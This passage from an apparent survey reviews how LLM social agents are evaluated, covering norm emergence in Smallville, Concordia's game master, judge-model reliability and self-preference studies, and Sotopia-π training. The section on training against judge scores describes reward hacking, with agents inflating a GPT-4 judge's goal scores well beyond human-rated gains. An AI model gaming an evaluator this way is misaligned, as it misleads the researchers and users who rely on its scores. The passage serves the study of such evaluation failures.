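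Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, used Smallville to study customs directly. They put ten agents with conflicting habits in and around a café for two days. Some liked to smoke, talk loudly or tip, and others objected. Three "norm entrepreneurs" began with norms of their own and tried to persuade the other seven agents, who had none at the start.

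Each agent keeps a list of personal norms, each scored from 1 to 100 for importance. When an agent sees behavior that conflicts with its norms, it may speak to the offender. The offender then looks for a possible norm in the conversation and checks that it matches what was said, doesn't duplicate an existing norm, has the right type (a common practice or a requirement), and doesn't contradict the offender's other norms. If the norm passes, the offender adds it to its own list, which it consults when it plans and acts.

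In all five runs, every agent had accepted and was following "no smoking indoors" and "be quiet in public" by the end of the second day. More than 70% of the agents had accepted the main norms within a quarter of a day, but it took nearly three quarters of a day for the same share to follow them, and longer for tipping.

Thirty people then evaluated the agents. Each took the role of a single agent, read its description, watched a replay of its two days and rated samples of its decisions from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Agreement that the agent's plans complied with its personal norms averaged 6.43, and agreement that its actions did averaged 6.40.

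These scores measure whether the agents followed their own norms, not whether other people would accept their conduct. At 9:00 on the first day, Carlos Gomez, a poet and longtime smoker, was smoking in the café. Tamara Taylor, who is pregnant and sensitive to smoke, explained the harm, and he apologized and put the cigarette out. Twelve minutes later he was smoking again, and Abigail Chen, a norm entrepreneur, told him that the café prohibited it. His list of norms did not include "no smoking indoors" until 9:17, so neither cigarette violated his own norms, though both bothered the people around him.

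Once all ten agents hold the same norm, following one's own norms is the same as following the community's. But the shared norm may still be a bad one, and neither the four checks nor the evaluators' questions about compliance cover harm. If the agents had adopted "do not serve foreigners" and acted on it, an evaluator who answered the question as written would have had to give them a 7. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that harmful norms could arise and leave the problem to future work.

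The tipping norm shows how little the compliance score depends on a norm's content. Five agents initially favored tipping and five opposed it, but the researchers had assigned two of the three entrepreneurs to favor it, and tipping prevailed in every run. If the entrepreneurs had opposed tipping, a norm against it might have spread instead, and agents who followed that norm would have received the same high scores.

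Ren and colleagues also tracked the number of social conflicts, which rose at first and then fell almost to zero. This count comes closer to measuring whether agents found one another's conduct acceptable, although a group can also be free of conflict because everyone has accepted a bad rule. Only one person scored each agent's compliance, so nobody can calculate how far evaluators would have agreed. Asking evaluators to play the agent may also have made them more sympathetic to it.

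### Outcomes that Concordia can count

Some outcomes in a simulated town take little judgment to score. Park and colleagues found that 13 of 25 agents had heard about Isabella's party, up from one, and that five of the 12 she had invited came. Four of the seven who stayed away had expressed interest but made no plan to go. These counts don't show whether it was rude of those four to stay away.

*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) introduced Concordia, a software library that makes this kind of counting part of the simulation. In Concordia, a program built around a language model acts as the game master, a role taken from tabletop games such as Dungeons and Dragons, where one player narrates the world and rules on what the others may do.

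An agent states in plain English what it is trying to do. The game master decides what happens and records it as an event. It then works out which agents noticed and updates the *grounded variables*, quantities the researchers chose to track, such as money, possessions or votes. If an agent with $30 tries to pay $40 for dinner, the game master can reject the payment and tell the agent that it has too little money. If the dinner costs $20, the game master records the purchase and reduces the agent's balance to $10.

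At the end of a simulation, a researcher can read off how much money each agent has, who won the election, how much the agents traded or what the average price was. No rater has to judge the transcript, so leniency and differences in how people use a scale do not arise at that stage.

They can enter earlier, though, because the game master's own decisions are language-model output. Vezhnevets and colleagues write the step as

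e ~ p(· | f(z), a)

Here a is the action the agent attempts, z is the game master's description of the current state of the world, f turns that description into a prompt, and p is the language model. The symbol ~ means that the event e is a random draw from the model's possible answers, so the same action can have a different result in another run. If an agent leaves some coins on the counter and walks out, the game master has to decide whether the agent has paid. Ordinary code can subtract the payment from the agent's balance exactly, but the balance will still be wrong if the game master's decision was wrong.

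In a 2024 contest at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, a second language-model component scored agents using the outcomes that the game master had generated. According to *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted final agents, which the organizers ranked by average returns across the scenarios. The scenarios rewarded skillful cooperation, so a high return was some evidence of social competence, but it did not show that the agent had been tactful or honest.

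*Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (2025), which covers a later version of Concordia, lists enforcing strict evaluation protocols among the roles designers can give the game master. Still, money and votes cover only a small part of social conduct, so researchers need raters for the rest. Two projects from 2026 tested how well judge models could serve as raters.

### Emotional fit and social rules in Sentipolis

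In *Sentipolis*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave lasting emotions to the 25 residents of a town like Smallville. In most simulations, an agent that has just had a bitter argument can be cheerful at the next meeting. Here, each agent's mood is a set of three numbers, for pleasure, energy and sense of control. Conversations change these numbers, which then move halfway back to neutral every two hours.

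To see whether this improved behavior, the researchers adapted Sotopia's scoring into a six-dimension rubric. The table lists each dimension and the agreement among human annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Dimension | Range | What the rater judges | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0 to 10 | Whether the agent notices the other's feelings and responds to them | 0.575 |
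| Emotional appropriateness | 0 to 10 | Whether its emotion suits the situation in kind and strength | 0.774 |
| Emotional continuity | 0 to 10 | Whether its feelings carry over from earlier exchanges | 0.871 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether it seems natural and in character | 0.806 |
| Communication | 0 to 10 | Whether it is clear and responsive | 0.737 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Whether it breaks norms, moral rules or laws | none given |

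"Appropriateness" is narrower here than in the rest of the literature because it concerns only the agent's emotions. The judge is instructed to mark down replies that are too formal, too polite or apparently scripted. An agent could insult a colleague and still score well if its level of anger suited the situation.

Three judge models scored the conversations, and the researchers compared one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with human annotators who were graduate-level linguists. On emotional appropriateness, agreement between the judge and the annotators was 0.626, compared with 0.774 among the annotators. By Krippendorff's rule of thumb, 0.8 is reliable and 0.667 is the minimum for tentative conclusions, so agreement among the annotators was just short of reliable and agreement with the judge was below the minimum.

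The judge's agreement with people may be lower than 0.626. Fu and colleagues label their overall human-judge result as covering three people plus Sonnet, so three of the six pairs of raters include only people. If they calculated the 0.626 in the same way, the judge's own agreement with people would be nearer 0.48. The overall result, 0.825, is higher than the judge's best result on any single dimension (0.732, for believability), probably because it pools dimensions whose typical scores differ, which gives raters credit for reproducing those differences.

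This level of agreement is too low to decide whether one agent reacted appropriately in one conversation, but it is high enough to compare the average emotional fit of two systems when the difference is large. For example, Sonnet's average score for agents running on GPT-5.2 rose from 5.58 to 8.80 when the agents had lasting emotions, and the other two judges' scores also rose clearly.

The social-rule scores have no human check, because the conversations that the annotators read contained almost no violations, too few for an agreement coefficient to be informative. Sampling more suspected violations would have helped. Agents running on the model Kimi-K2 could have supplied them, since Sonnet gave those agents an average of −2.74.

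The three judges ranked the models similarly on social rules, with an average correlation of 0.85, but differed greatly over how much misconduct there was. Sonnet gave Qwen3 agents an average score of −1.57, compared with −0.46 from DeepSeek-V3.2 and −0.23 from GPT-5.1. Without human scores, nobody can tell which judge was most accurate.

Fu and colleagues consider the violations realistic, because people also break minor norms when upset. They add that every model stayed within socially tolerable limits, since no average fell below −3, the lower end of their rubric's range for minor violations. But an average can't show this, because an agent that committed a serious offense worth −8 in a third of its conversations and behaved perfectly in the rest would average −2.67.

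### Simulated people who cooperate too well

If minor misconduct can make a simulation more realistic, a high score for good conduct may be a sign that the simulation is unrealistic. Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) pursued this idea in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*. Their framework, CoCoEval, starts from 300 excerpts of real meetings and debates. A language model reads a summary, a description of the participants and the last 30 turns, and writes the next 30 turns for all the participants. The researchers compare these turns with what the real participants said next.

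A judge model rates the whole continuation of each conversation from 1 to 10 for consistency (whether it is coherent and agrees with what came before) and for collaborativeness (whether the speakers help one another toward shared aims). The judge also looks for turns that show any of ten troublesome behaviors, including misunderstanding, repetition, interruption, evasive answers and unclear intent.

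Five doctoral students in language technology checked both methods without knowing which conversations were real. To check the first, they rated 54 conversations. The Spearman correlation between their ratings and those of the judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, was 0.546 for consistency and 0.586 for collaborativeness. Correlating each student's ratings with the average of the other four students' ratings gave 0.521 and 0.441, so the judge agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with one another.

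That makes o4-mini a reasonable substitute for one of these students, but the students were not very consistent themselves. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.55 to 0.59 means the judge and a person would rank two conversations in the same order about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An average over 300 conversations is much more reliable because random errors largely cancel, although any bias toward one kind of conversation remains.

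The result also applies to only one judge, o4-mini. On the same conversations, Claude Opus 4's correlations were only 0.223 and 0.177, and two versions of GPT-5.1 did little better on consistency. Kamoi and colleagues chose o4-mini because it agreed best with the students. Choosing the best of four judges on a sample of 54 tends to overstate that judge's agreement, so o4-mini's correlations would probably be somewhat lower on new conversations.

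These errors were far too small to explain the difference between real and simulated people. Real continuations averaged 5.2 for consistency and 5.7 for collaborativeness. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4 simply to imitate the participants, the averages ranged from 8.2 to 9.9. In one real meeting about designing a remote control, the participants contradicted one another about whether infrared remotes need to be pointed at the device. In GPT-4.1's version, they agreed on the features, assigned tasks with deadlines and ended the meeting within the 30 turns.

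Some models overdid the ten behaviors when told to include them as often as the earlier conversation had. GPT-4.1, writing one turn at a time, fell to 1.3 on both scales. Further training on real conversations seemed to work much better, with averages of 5.3 and 5.7, almost identical to those of real people. But the turn-by-turn counts showed that the scores were similar for quite different reasons. The trained model repeated itself 3.76 times per continuation, compared with 0.71 times in the real ones, and its characters kept agreeing with what somebody had just said.

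The turn-by-turn counts are more informative, but they are not exact either. The five students checked them on 1,080 turns from 36 conversations. For unclear intent, the judge's counts correlated with the students' at 0.672, but it flagged 42 turns while the students flagged 9.8 on average. The judge undercounted interruptions, flagging 12 turns compared with the students' average of 33.4. For logical contradictions, the correlation was only 0.044.

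The judge therefore probably overstates how often real people are unclear and understates how often they interrupt. It found neither behavior in the 300 conversations that GPT-4.1 wrote one turn at a time without special instructions. Because the judge probably flags unclear intent too often, finding none is fairly good evidence that these conversations differ from those of real people in that respect. It may, however, have missed some interruptions.

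## Experiments on whether judge models favor their own text

Several of the judge models described so far scored text from their own company's models or from themselves. OpenAI's o4-mini rated conversations that GPT-4.1 had written, and GPT-4 scored its own play in Sotopia. Such judges may show *self-preference*, a tendency to rate their own text higher than its quality warrants.

A strong model often writes the better text, and a good judge should then choose it. Suppose a judge model compares 100 pairs of replies, each containing one of its own and one from another model. If people prefer the judge's reply in 60 pairs and the judge prefers it in 70, the judge chooses its own replies 10 percentage points more often than people's choices justify.

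The excess doesn't show how often the judge was wrong. The judge might have chosen its own reply in all 60 pairs where people preferred it and in 10 of the 40 where people preferred the other reply, for an error rate of 25% on those 40. Or it might have chosen its own reply in 45 of the 60 and 25 of the 40, which also totals 70 but gives an error rate of 62.5% on the 40.

### Recognition and predictable text

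Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether judges favor their own text because they recognize it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each summarized news articles from two collections. Each model then saw pairs of summaries, one its own and one by another model or a person, and picked the better one. In a separate test, it picked the one it thought it had written. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results, because Llama 2 reversed 89% of its choices when the order changed and GPT-4 reversed 25%.

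The study had no human ratings for comparison, but some bias can be detected by adding the probabilities that two judges give to their own summaries winning. If the sum is above 1, at least one judge is overrating its own summary. For example, if GPT-4 gave its summary a 0.7 chance of beating GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 gave its own a 0.5 chance of winning, the sum would be 1.2. The sum was above 1 for every pair of judges.

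Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. They then used 500 articles to train GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, and both passed 90%. Self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length or counting vowels, fell on the same line.

As the researchers say, this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. The training also made the models more confident in their choices generally, which could have changed both measures. A test with labels gives better evidence of a causal link. When the researchers swapped the names on the summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favored whichever summary carried their own name, but only in one of the two news collections.

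Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, added human votes, taken from 33,000 Chatbot Arena dialogues. Their formula compares two rates of agreement with people:

bias = P(judge picks its own reply | people prefer that reply) − P(judge picks the other reply | people prefer the other reply)

A value of 0 means the judge agrees with people equally often no matter who wrote the better reply. The two possible judges in the invented example would score 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and 0.75 − 0.375 = 0.375.

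GPT-4's bias was 0.520, the difference between its rates of agreement with people when they preferred its reply and when they preferred the other one. People preferred GPT-4's reply in 1,960 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of them (0.945). They preferred the other reply in 278 pairs, and GPT-4 agreed in only 118 (0.425). Over all 2,238 pairs, GPT-4 chose its own reply only 2.3 points more often than people did (89.9% versus 87.6%), although it wrongly favored itself in 58% of the pairs where people preferred the other reply.

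Even so, something other than authorship may explain the 0.520. GPT-4's replies won seven times as often as they lost, so a judge that looked only for features common in winning replies, such as detail, would also miss many of GPT-4's losses.

Wataoka and colleagues thought the cause was familiarity, which they measured with *perplexity*, or how surprising a text is to a given model. For a text of n tokens,

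perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token. Most of the judges chose low-perplexity replies more readily than people did, and it made little difference whether the judge had written them. Since a model's own text is usually predictable to that model, self-preference could be a side effect of a general liking for predictable text.

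Perplexity does not fully explain self-preference. The researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the strongest bias. One smaller model, oasst-pythia-12b, favored predictable text more than people did but undervalued its own replies. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) found that self-preference was more closely related to recognition and text length than to perplexity.

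### Checkable answers and a stricter control

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, all of which have right answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Judges that were better at a task chose their own answers more often, and those choices were mostly justified. In the mathematics cases where exactly one answer was right, 96.57% of Qwen2.5-72B's choices in its own favor were correct.

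But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model is rarely wrong. A model that solves 96 of 100 problems might choose its own answer on all 96 and on three of the four it missed. Then 97% of its self-preference is justified, even though it favors itself in 75% of the cases where it shouldn't.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) offered another explanation for those errors. A model that got a problem wrong may be unable to judge anyone's answer to it. Its mistakes as a judge would then look like self-preference only because the wrong answer it is judging is always its own.

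They tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and keeping the better answer unchanged. Self-preference is then the difference between two probabilities:

P(judge picks its own inferior answer) − P(judge picks another model's inferior answer)

They applied this control to the experiments from four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. The table shows a few of the results.

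| Judge and task | Chance of picking its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, factual questions | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual questions | 35.5% | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, open-ended instructions | 39.1% | 6.8 |
| GPT-4, one set of news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 |

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. On summaries, GPT-4 was more likely to pick another model's inferior text than its own, which weakens the evidence that it favored itself there. Chen and colleagues had found that judges favored their own wrong answers less if they reasoned before the verdict, but with the control this benefit was inconsistent, and some Qwen judges got worse.

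The control may remove too much for some purposes. If a judge scores all familiar text higher, and the substitute answer is as familiar to it as its own, the subtraction removes the effect that Wataoka and colleagues described. That is appropriate for testing whether a judge favors text because it wrote it. The effect still matters when comparing agents, because a judge that overrates every model in its family equally will still distort the ranking.

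Newer judges show large effects under other controls. Pombal and colleagues had 12 judges check answers against yes-or-no criteria, some of which a program could verify. On programming tests, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failed code as failed code from unrelated models. When the researchers grouped the problems by how hard they were to judge, the ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and zero in the easiest. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts, so the large ratio comes from few errors. On another set of checkable criteria, the bias was statistically clear for only two of the 12 judges.

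Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing ones, but the other judges also ranked them first, so the gap was only 0.97 places. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for a Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. No completed physician review shows which rankings were right, and a judge that disagrees with the other seven may sometimes be correct.

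Researchers now mainly dispute the size and cause of the bias. The raw rate at which judges choose their own text greatly exaggerates it, but Roytburg and colleagues accept that some of the bias is real, and in their data it was often larger in larger models. Judges differ so much that an average from one study is a poor estimate of any particular judge's bias.

### When one model fills several roles

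In a simulation, the same model may write the scenario, play both the agent and its partner, and judge the result. GPT-4 did all of this in parts of Sotopia, although the researchers corrected its scenarios. Each overlap can distort the score differently.

A model that both writes the scenarios and plays the agent may face situations it already handles well, since it tends to invent familiar problems and characters. A model that both writes the scenarios and judges the agents may mark down a solution that differs from the one it planned. Both effects are plausible, but none of the experiments described here isolates them.

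When the agent and the partner are the same model, they may understand each other unusually easily or make the same mistakes. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), changing only the model that played the customer changed a GPT-4o agent's success rate by nearly nine points. The agent did slightly better with a GPT-4o customer than with a Claude Sonnet 3.7 customer (67.8% against 67.0%), but the difference is too small to show that sharing a model helps.

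A simulated user can also make every agent look better than it is. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) cites several studies in which models playing users adopted the polite, cooperative manner of an assistant, which led researchers to overestimate the agents. If the same model is also the judge, it may not detect the problem. For example, it might rate its own simulated customer as realistic even if the customer forgives a serious failure after one apology.

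Ordinary self-preference can occur when the same model is both agent and judge. Researchers don't always avoid this risk, even when they intend to. *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026) requires the partner, agent and judge to come from different model families, but its experiments used one Gemini model as both partner and judge while also testing Gemini agents. DeepSeek-V4-Pro served as a second judge as a check, but it was also one of the agents tested.

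### From short texts to conversations

Self-preference may be weaker in simulated conversations than in summaries, for four reasons. The agent's partner writes about half of the text. The agent plays a character, so it may sound less like itself. Part of the score may depend on plain facts, such as the price a buyer paid. Finally, most simulations have the judge rate one episode at a time, and Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when judges compared two texts directly.

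Other differences could make self-preference stronger. A long conversation contains more clues to who wrote it. Social conduct also has no answer key, so the judge has more freedom. In the medical conversations that Pombal and colleagues studied, criteria about communication produced more self-preference than criteria about accuracy. The control that Roytburg and colleagues used is also hard to apply here. It requires a reply from another agent in the same situation that is known to be inferior, but two agents' conversations diverge after the first few turns.

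A few recent studies have measured the bias in conversations. Ansari and colleagues had their eight models play doctors in 200 training cases. A Mistral model outside the comparison played every patient, so no doctor model talked to a model from its own family. Each judge ranked all eight conversations at four lengths.

| Visible turns | Places by which judges favored their own conversations |
|---|---|
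| 2 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.61 |

The bias was about half as large as it was for single answers, and it did not clearly change with the number of turns. Eight turns is short, since the doctor speaks only four times and a Sotopia episode can last 20 turns. Text length had a much larger association with rank. At four turns or more, a conversation with twice as much text ranked nearly three places higher.

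Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, studied simulated complaints to airlines, hotels and other businesses. GPT-5 played the customers in the main experiments, served as the main judge and was one of the seven agents tested. Scores ran from 1 to 5 and measured how fairly the agent treated the customer, handled the process and settled the complaint.

The researchers had four judges rescore the same conversations and put their scores on a common scale. Compared with the other three judges, each judge scored its own model family most generously. The advantage was 0.27 standard deviations for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.19 for Qwen3-32B, 0.15 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.09 for GPT-5. This hardly affected the ranking. GPT-5 came first and DeepSeek second with every judge, and the only change was that the DeepSeek judge placed Gemini above Llama.

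For agents in the middle of the ranking, the choice of customer model mattered more than self-preference. When DeepSeek played the customers instead of GPT-5, Gemini's average rose from 2.73 to 3.23 and it moved from fifth place to third, while Qwen fell from third to fifth. Agents scored almost no higher when their own model played the customer. GPT-5 scored 3.59 with a GPT-5 customer and 3.53 with a DeepSeek one, and DeepSeek scored 3.64 with both.

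*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) also found no advantage when the same model played both assistant and user. Simulated users accepted 49.5% of a Claude assistant's suggestions when Claude played the user and about 80% when GPT-5-mini or Qwen did. Claude had the highest acceptance rate of the four assistants with all three user models.

*Claw-Eval* (2026) replaced the simulated user and the judge together and reran the conversations. It explains that rescoring old transcripts is an incomplete test because they still contain the original simulated user's behavior.

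| User and judge | Claude as agent | Gemini as agent | GPT-5.4 as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 65.8% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.2% | 57.9% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 34.2% | 47.4% |

Claude came first whichever model played the user and the judge. Its lead was no larger when Claude filled those roles, which is evidence against a bias toward Claude. However, GPT-5.4 beat Gemini only when GPT-5.4 was also the user and the judge, which could be self-preference or chance. The percentages are all consistent with a set of 38 tasks. If so, Claude's smallest lead, 2.6 points, is a single task. Because the user and the judge changed together, the results can't show which one caused a difference.

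### Other judges, panels and human ratings

The simplest remedy is to use a judge from a different model family. This removes direct self-preference, but the new judge has its own biases. In the complaint study, Llama scored GPT-5 0.22 standard deviations lower than the other judges did, and DeepSeek favored GPT-5 almost as much as it favored itself. If a comparison covers all the major families, there may also be no strong judge left to use. Hiding the agents' names is not enough to prevent self-preference either. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places, so judges evidently respond to the text itself.

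A panel of judges dilutes each member's bias. If one judge in five overrates models from its own family by half a point, the panel's average rises by a tenth of a point. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. In *AURA-Eval* (2026), which judged whether agents had acted safely, replacing the panel member from the agent's company changed the share of safe verdicts by at most two percentage points, which could be chance. Since only one of the three panel members changed, that test could easily miss a moderate bias in a single judge.

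Panels are less useful against errors that all the judges share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with those of 100 people. The number of independent votes in a panel is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Here φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. However many judges with that correlation a researcher adds, the total can't exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Similarly, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.51, and that varying the model family did not remove the shared errors.

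These results come from short texts, but they suggest that using a panel of judges from different model families should partly cancel out favoritism in a simulation, because each judge favors a different agent. A panel won't correct a preference that all its judges share. This matters most when a simulation compares models with people, since all three judges in the study by Panickssery and colleagues favored their own summaries most strongly when the alternatives were written by people.

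Comparing a judge's scores with human ratings can reveal both kinds of error. Ng and colleagues had three people score 200 complaint dialogues. GPT-5's Spearman correlations with the human scores ranged from 0.789 to 0.831 across the three dimensions, about as high as those between the human raters. Llama 3.3 70B's correlations were only slightly lower, but its average error was 0.59 to 0.76 points, compared with 0.35 to 0.42 for GPT-5.

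To detect self-preference, researchers also have to compare the judge's scores with human ratings separately for each agent. In Sotopia, GPT-4 scored GPT-3.5's play more generously than its own, relative to human ratings. If errors are as large as GPT-5's in the complaint study, a rough calculation suggests that detecting a bonus of a tenth of a point on one dimension would take about 180 human-rated dialogues per agent, while Ng and colleagues had 200 in total.

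## Sotopia-π, Sotopia-RL and training on the judge's scores

The judge models described so far only compare agents that are already trained. Since 2024, researchers have also used judges' scores to train agents. The agent plays many episodes, a judge model scores them, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. This is inexpensive because nobody has to write or rate conversations by hand. But the agent adapts to the judge, so it can learn the judge's errors as well as its accurate judgments.

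### Why a useful ranking can fail as a training target

Suppose that a judge's score J for an episode is the sum of the episode's true quality Q and an error E that has nothing to do with quality:

J = Q + E

A researcher who keeps only the highest-scoring episodes selects for both true quality and the judge's error. If r is the correlation between the judge's score J and true quality Q, episodes that score one point above average are only about r² points better than average. In the original Sotopia study, GPT-4's goal scores correlated with people's at 0.71, and 0.71² is about 0.5. By this rough estimate, about half of the gain from selecting on GPT-4's score would be real. The true share may be higher, since human ratings contain errors too.

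Training can also produce behavior that no untrained agent showed. For example, a judge might add half a point whenever replies double in length. If every untrained agent writes about 40 words a turn, this bias doesn't affect their ranking. But an agent that has learned to write 80 words gets half a point it did not earn. The judge has not changed, and its old correlation with human scores was correct, but the researchers measured that correlation on agents that wrote 40 words.

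*Over-optimization for the judge* is training that raises the judge's score more than the quality it is meant to measure. An over-optimized agent may still have improved, but by less than its score did. Researchers in this field mostly use the broader term *reward hacking*, which covers any case where an agent collects reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

### How Sotopia-π trained a small model

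In Sotopia-π, Wang, Yu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, in three steps. They first created new tasks so that the agent would not train on the test tasks. They drew short prompts from three datasets about everyday social life, and GPT-4 turned them into 462 scenarios, each with two private goals. In one scenario, two friends on a road trip have packed no food and are hours from the nearest place to eat. One wants to carry on for the adventure and the other wants to turn back. The researchers reused Sotopia's 40 characters and did not check the new tasks by hand.

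Sotopia-π then collected 1,000 conversations for each round of training, using 100 tasks with ten pairs of characters per task. GPT-4 played both characters in the conversations used for *behavior cloning*, or imitation, and the small model played both in those used for *self-reinforcement*.

In the last step, GPT-4 scored how fully each character had achieved its goal, and the researchers kept the higher-scoring conversations for training. They used only the goal score because it had matched human ratings most closely in the original study. For self-reinforcement, they kept the top fifth of the conversations on each task. For imitation, they kept the best two for each character, plus others that cleared a threshold based on average scores. They split these conversations into single turns and trained the small model to produce each character's next action from what that character could see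 at the time. The best agent was trained by imitation first, then by self-reinforcement.

GPT-4 both selected the training data and did the final scoring. Across all 90 Sotopia scenarios, it gave the best agent 7.62 for goals, up from 5.07 before training. GPT-4 also scored 7.62 as a player, so by that score alone, the 7-billion-parameter agent matched the strongest player in the original study.

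### Human ratings of the Sotopia-π agents

Wang, Yu and colleagues paid people to check this on the 14 hard scenarios, with two conversations per scenario for each model. GPT-3.5 was always the partner, and two people rated each conversation without knowing which model had played which character. When the two disagreed strongly, as they did for about a fifth of the data, the researchers replaced their ratings with new ones. The table gives each model's average goal score over its 28 conversations.

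| Agent | Scored by GPT-4 | Scored by people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
| Self-reinforcement only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| Imitation only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| Imitation, then self-reinforcement | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

The GPT-4 judge scored the best trained agent 1.42 points higher than people did (5.71 against 4.29) and the GPT-4 agent 0.64 points higher (5.89 against 5.25). The trained agent was therefore 0.18 points behind the GPT-4 agent on the judge's scores and 0.96 behind on people's. Training had raised the judge's score by 2.46 points and people's by 1.40, which is 57% as much.

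Most of the inflation came from imitation, which widened the gap between the judge's scores and people's from 0.36 to 1.27. Adding self-reinforcement widened it only to 1.42. The small model may have learned GPT-4's manner more easily than its skill at getting results, and the judge may have given credit for the manner. Self-preference alone seems a less likely cause, because GPT-4 overrated its own play by much less than it overrated the imitation.

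The judge may also have become worse at telling the trained agent's good conversations from its bad ones. Its goal scores correlated with people's at 0.76 for the untrained model, 0.73 after imitation and 0.58 after both stages, but with only 28 conversations per model, the drop could be due to chance. The sample is also too small to settle some comparisons between agents. In people's scores, the trained agent's improvement on goals just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059), and its deficit against GPT-4 was not close to significant (p = 0.21).

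The evidence of improvement is stronger on other dimensions, which the researchers did not use to select the training data. The next table compares the best agent with the untrained model.

| Dimension | Gain according to GPT-4 | Gain according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 2.46 | 1.40 |
| Believability | 0.96 | 2.05 |
| Relationship | 1.36 | 1.91 |
| Social rules | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| Knowledge | 0.68 | −0.14 |
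| Financial and material benefits | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Secrets | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Overall score | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Human raters' scores rose significantly for believability, relationship and social rules, with the average for social rules going from −1.57 to −0.46. GPT-4's scores showed only a quarter of that gain on social rules, mainly because it had missed most of the untrained model's misconduct. GPT-4 also overstated progress on goals, and the two errors cancelled almost exactly in the overall score. Comparing only the overall gains, 0.92 and 0.91, would therefore make GPT-4 look like a nearly perfect judge.

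The agent's partner, GPT-3.5, also benefited from the training. Human raters gave GPT-3.5 an average goal score of 2.98 when it talked to the untrained model, 5.55 with the best trained agent and 3.64 with GPT-4. Wang, Yu and colleagues take this to mean that the trained agent reached more agreements that satisfied both sides. It may also have conceded too much, since its partner scored higher than it did. The two goal scores add up to 9.84 for the trained agent and its partner and 8.89 for GPT-4 and its partner, so the trained agent looks better if social competence includes how well the partner does.

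The researchers also examined one scenario in which a character wants to injure somebody, running it nine times per model. The untrained model and the two agents with only one stage of training expressed the intention to injure the person in every run. The best agent did so in 44% of runs, the same as GPT-4. The two agents with one stage of training used an average of 7.5 and 5.5 toxic words, compared with 3.6 for the untrained model and 0.9 for the best agent. Nine runs of one scenario are weak evidence, but a goal score does reward success at any goal, including a harmful one.

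The human ratings show that the agent had become more pleasant to interact with and broke fewer rules, but also that GPT-4 had inflated its goal score. If the researchers had relied only on GPT-4's scores, they would have reported that the agent nearly matched GPT-4 and missed much of the improvement in its conduct.

### Credit for single utterances in Sotopia-RL

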